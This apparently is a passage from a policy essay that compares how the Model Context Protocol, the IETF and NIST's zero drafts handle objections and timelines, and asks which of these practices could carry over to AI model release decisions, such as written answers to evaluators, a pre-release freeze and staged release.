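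Model Context Protocol working groups handle objections in three stages, according to the project's page on groups. A proposal passes automatically if nobody blocks it within five days, or ten if the matter is significant. A member who blocks it must object in writing and either suggest an alternative or state what would resolve the problem. The group then votes, and if that fails, the core maintainers step in. The maintainer who handles the dispute should not share an employer with the people involved, a sensible rule that suggests employers do matter.

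Only working group members can block a proposal, and becoming a member takes three months of sustained participation and a nomination. Until then, an outsider can argue against a proposal but not stop it. The author must record dissent in the proposal itself, including the objections raised and the alternatives considered. Readers can therefore find the case against a change in the same file as the change, which is more convenient than searching an IETF archive. However, the author may describe opponents unkindly or too briefly.

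MCP is also much faster than the IETF. SEP-1850, which set up the current proposal process, was created in November 2025, and the maintainers accepted it eight days later by eight votes to none (Model Context Protocol). A group working on file transfers published a rough design in November 2026 after about a month and hoped to have a stable version by the end of the year.

Since then the project has moved to a fixed timetable, with releases planned for the last Tuesday of March and September. According to Model Context Protocol's announcement, a proposal that isn't ready waits for a later release and does not delay the others. A similar rule might have helped the AI Preferences group.

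The comparison is somewhat unfair to the IETF. A small group of engineers can agree on a file format in weeks when their companies all want a working product, but publishers and AI companies want opposite things, and a different voting rule would not change that.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST has tried to help slower standards bodies get started faster. In March 2025 it announced a pilot of "zero drafts", early texts that it writes with public input and then offers to a standards body such as ISO as a starting point. The first topics included how to document AI models and datasets and how to test AI systems. NIST published outlines first so that people could object to the structure before the detailed text was written.

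A committee normally spends many months writing a first text, and most outsiders can't take part. A zero draft moves that work outside the committee, where anyone can comment without joining a national delegation or paying for a copy. This gives small charities one of their few chances to influence an international AI standard while the text is easiest to change.

The time saving is limited because the standards body still has to take the text through its own comment stages and ballots. Committee members may also distrust a complete text from one government and insist on starting again.

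Writing the draft that a committee starts from gives the drafters a lot of influence, because committees tend to edit the text they are given and seldom consider a different starting point. NIST should therefore send its record of comments with each draft. Without that record, an ISO delegate can't tell whether a missing safeguard is an oversight or a choice NIST made after hearing from industry.

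### What could carry over to release decisions

A company can't run a model release like an IETF working group, because it may be dangerous to show the model to everyone. But several of the volunteers' practices don't require that.

The most useful practice is probably the duty to answer objections on their merits. If an outside evaluator objected to a release, the company could answer in writing before making its decision, and publish both the objection and the answer with dangerous details removed. For example, if the evaluator had found a way around the biological safeguards, the company could disclose that without describing the method. OpenAI's record of its assessors' recommendations on gpt-oss suggests that this is practical.

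Members of the IETF's steering group also publish individual positions on a draft. Evaluators could do the same, choosing among "no objection", "objection" and "not enough time or access to judge". The third option would stop a company from presenting an evaluator's silence as approval. MCP's rule that silence means consent works fairly well for a file format that dozens of engineers have read, but it would be reckless for a model that four teams have tested under tight deadlines.

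One month before each release, the MCP project imposes a "hard freeze", after which it accepts only fixes for critical security problems and serious defects, each approved by a full vote of the core maintainers. An AI developer could also freeze a model and its safeguards a month before release. Evaluators would then have about 20 working days, the period the EU code suggests for most tests, to examine the version that customers will use. The developer would lose a month in a competitive market, and a fix during the freeze would still mean repeating some tests. Even so, a freeze would solve the common problem of evaluators receiving the final version only a few days before release.

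Open participation is much harder to copy. Under Alvestrand's principle of technical competence, the IETF should not lead where it can't gather the necessary expertise, and that is a reason against open participation here. Few IETF participants could judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and giving thousands of people an unrestricted version to test would create the risk they were assessing. Selected experts have to do this work, which makes it more important to know who selected them. This mattered for Dual_EC_DRBG because the specialists with the best access worked for the agency that had promoted the method.

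The "running code" test applies only partly to AI models. Engineers learn whether a protocol works by using it, and can issue a corrected version when it doesn't. An AI developer can do something similar by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing successively larger versions over nine months because it feared misuse. A developer can correct a model that stays on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has to find the serious problems in each version before releasing it.

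Finally, the IETF can tolerate mistakes partly because nobody has to adopt its standards. A company that thinks a protocol is insecure can refuse to install it. A hospital can't protect itself this way from a model that helps criminals attack its network, because the criminals choose whether to use it. Rough consensus among developers and their invited evaluators, however fairly reached, therefore isn't enough to justify releasing such a model unless someone in the process is assigned to represent the hospital.
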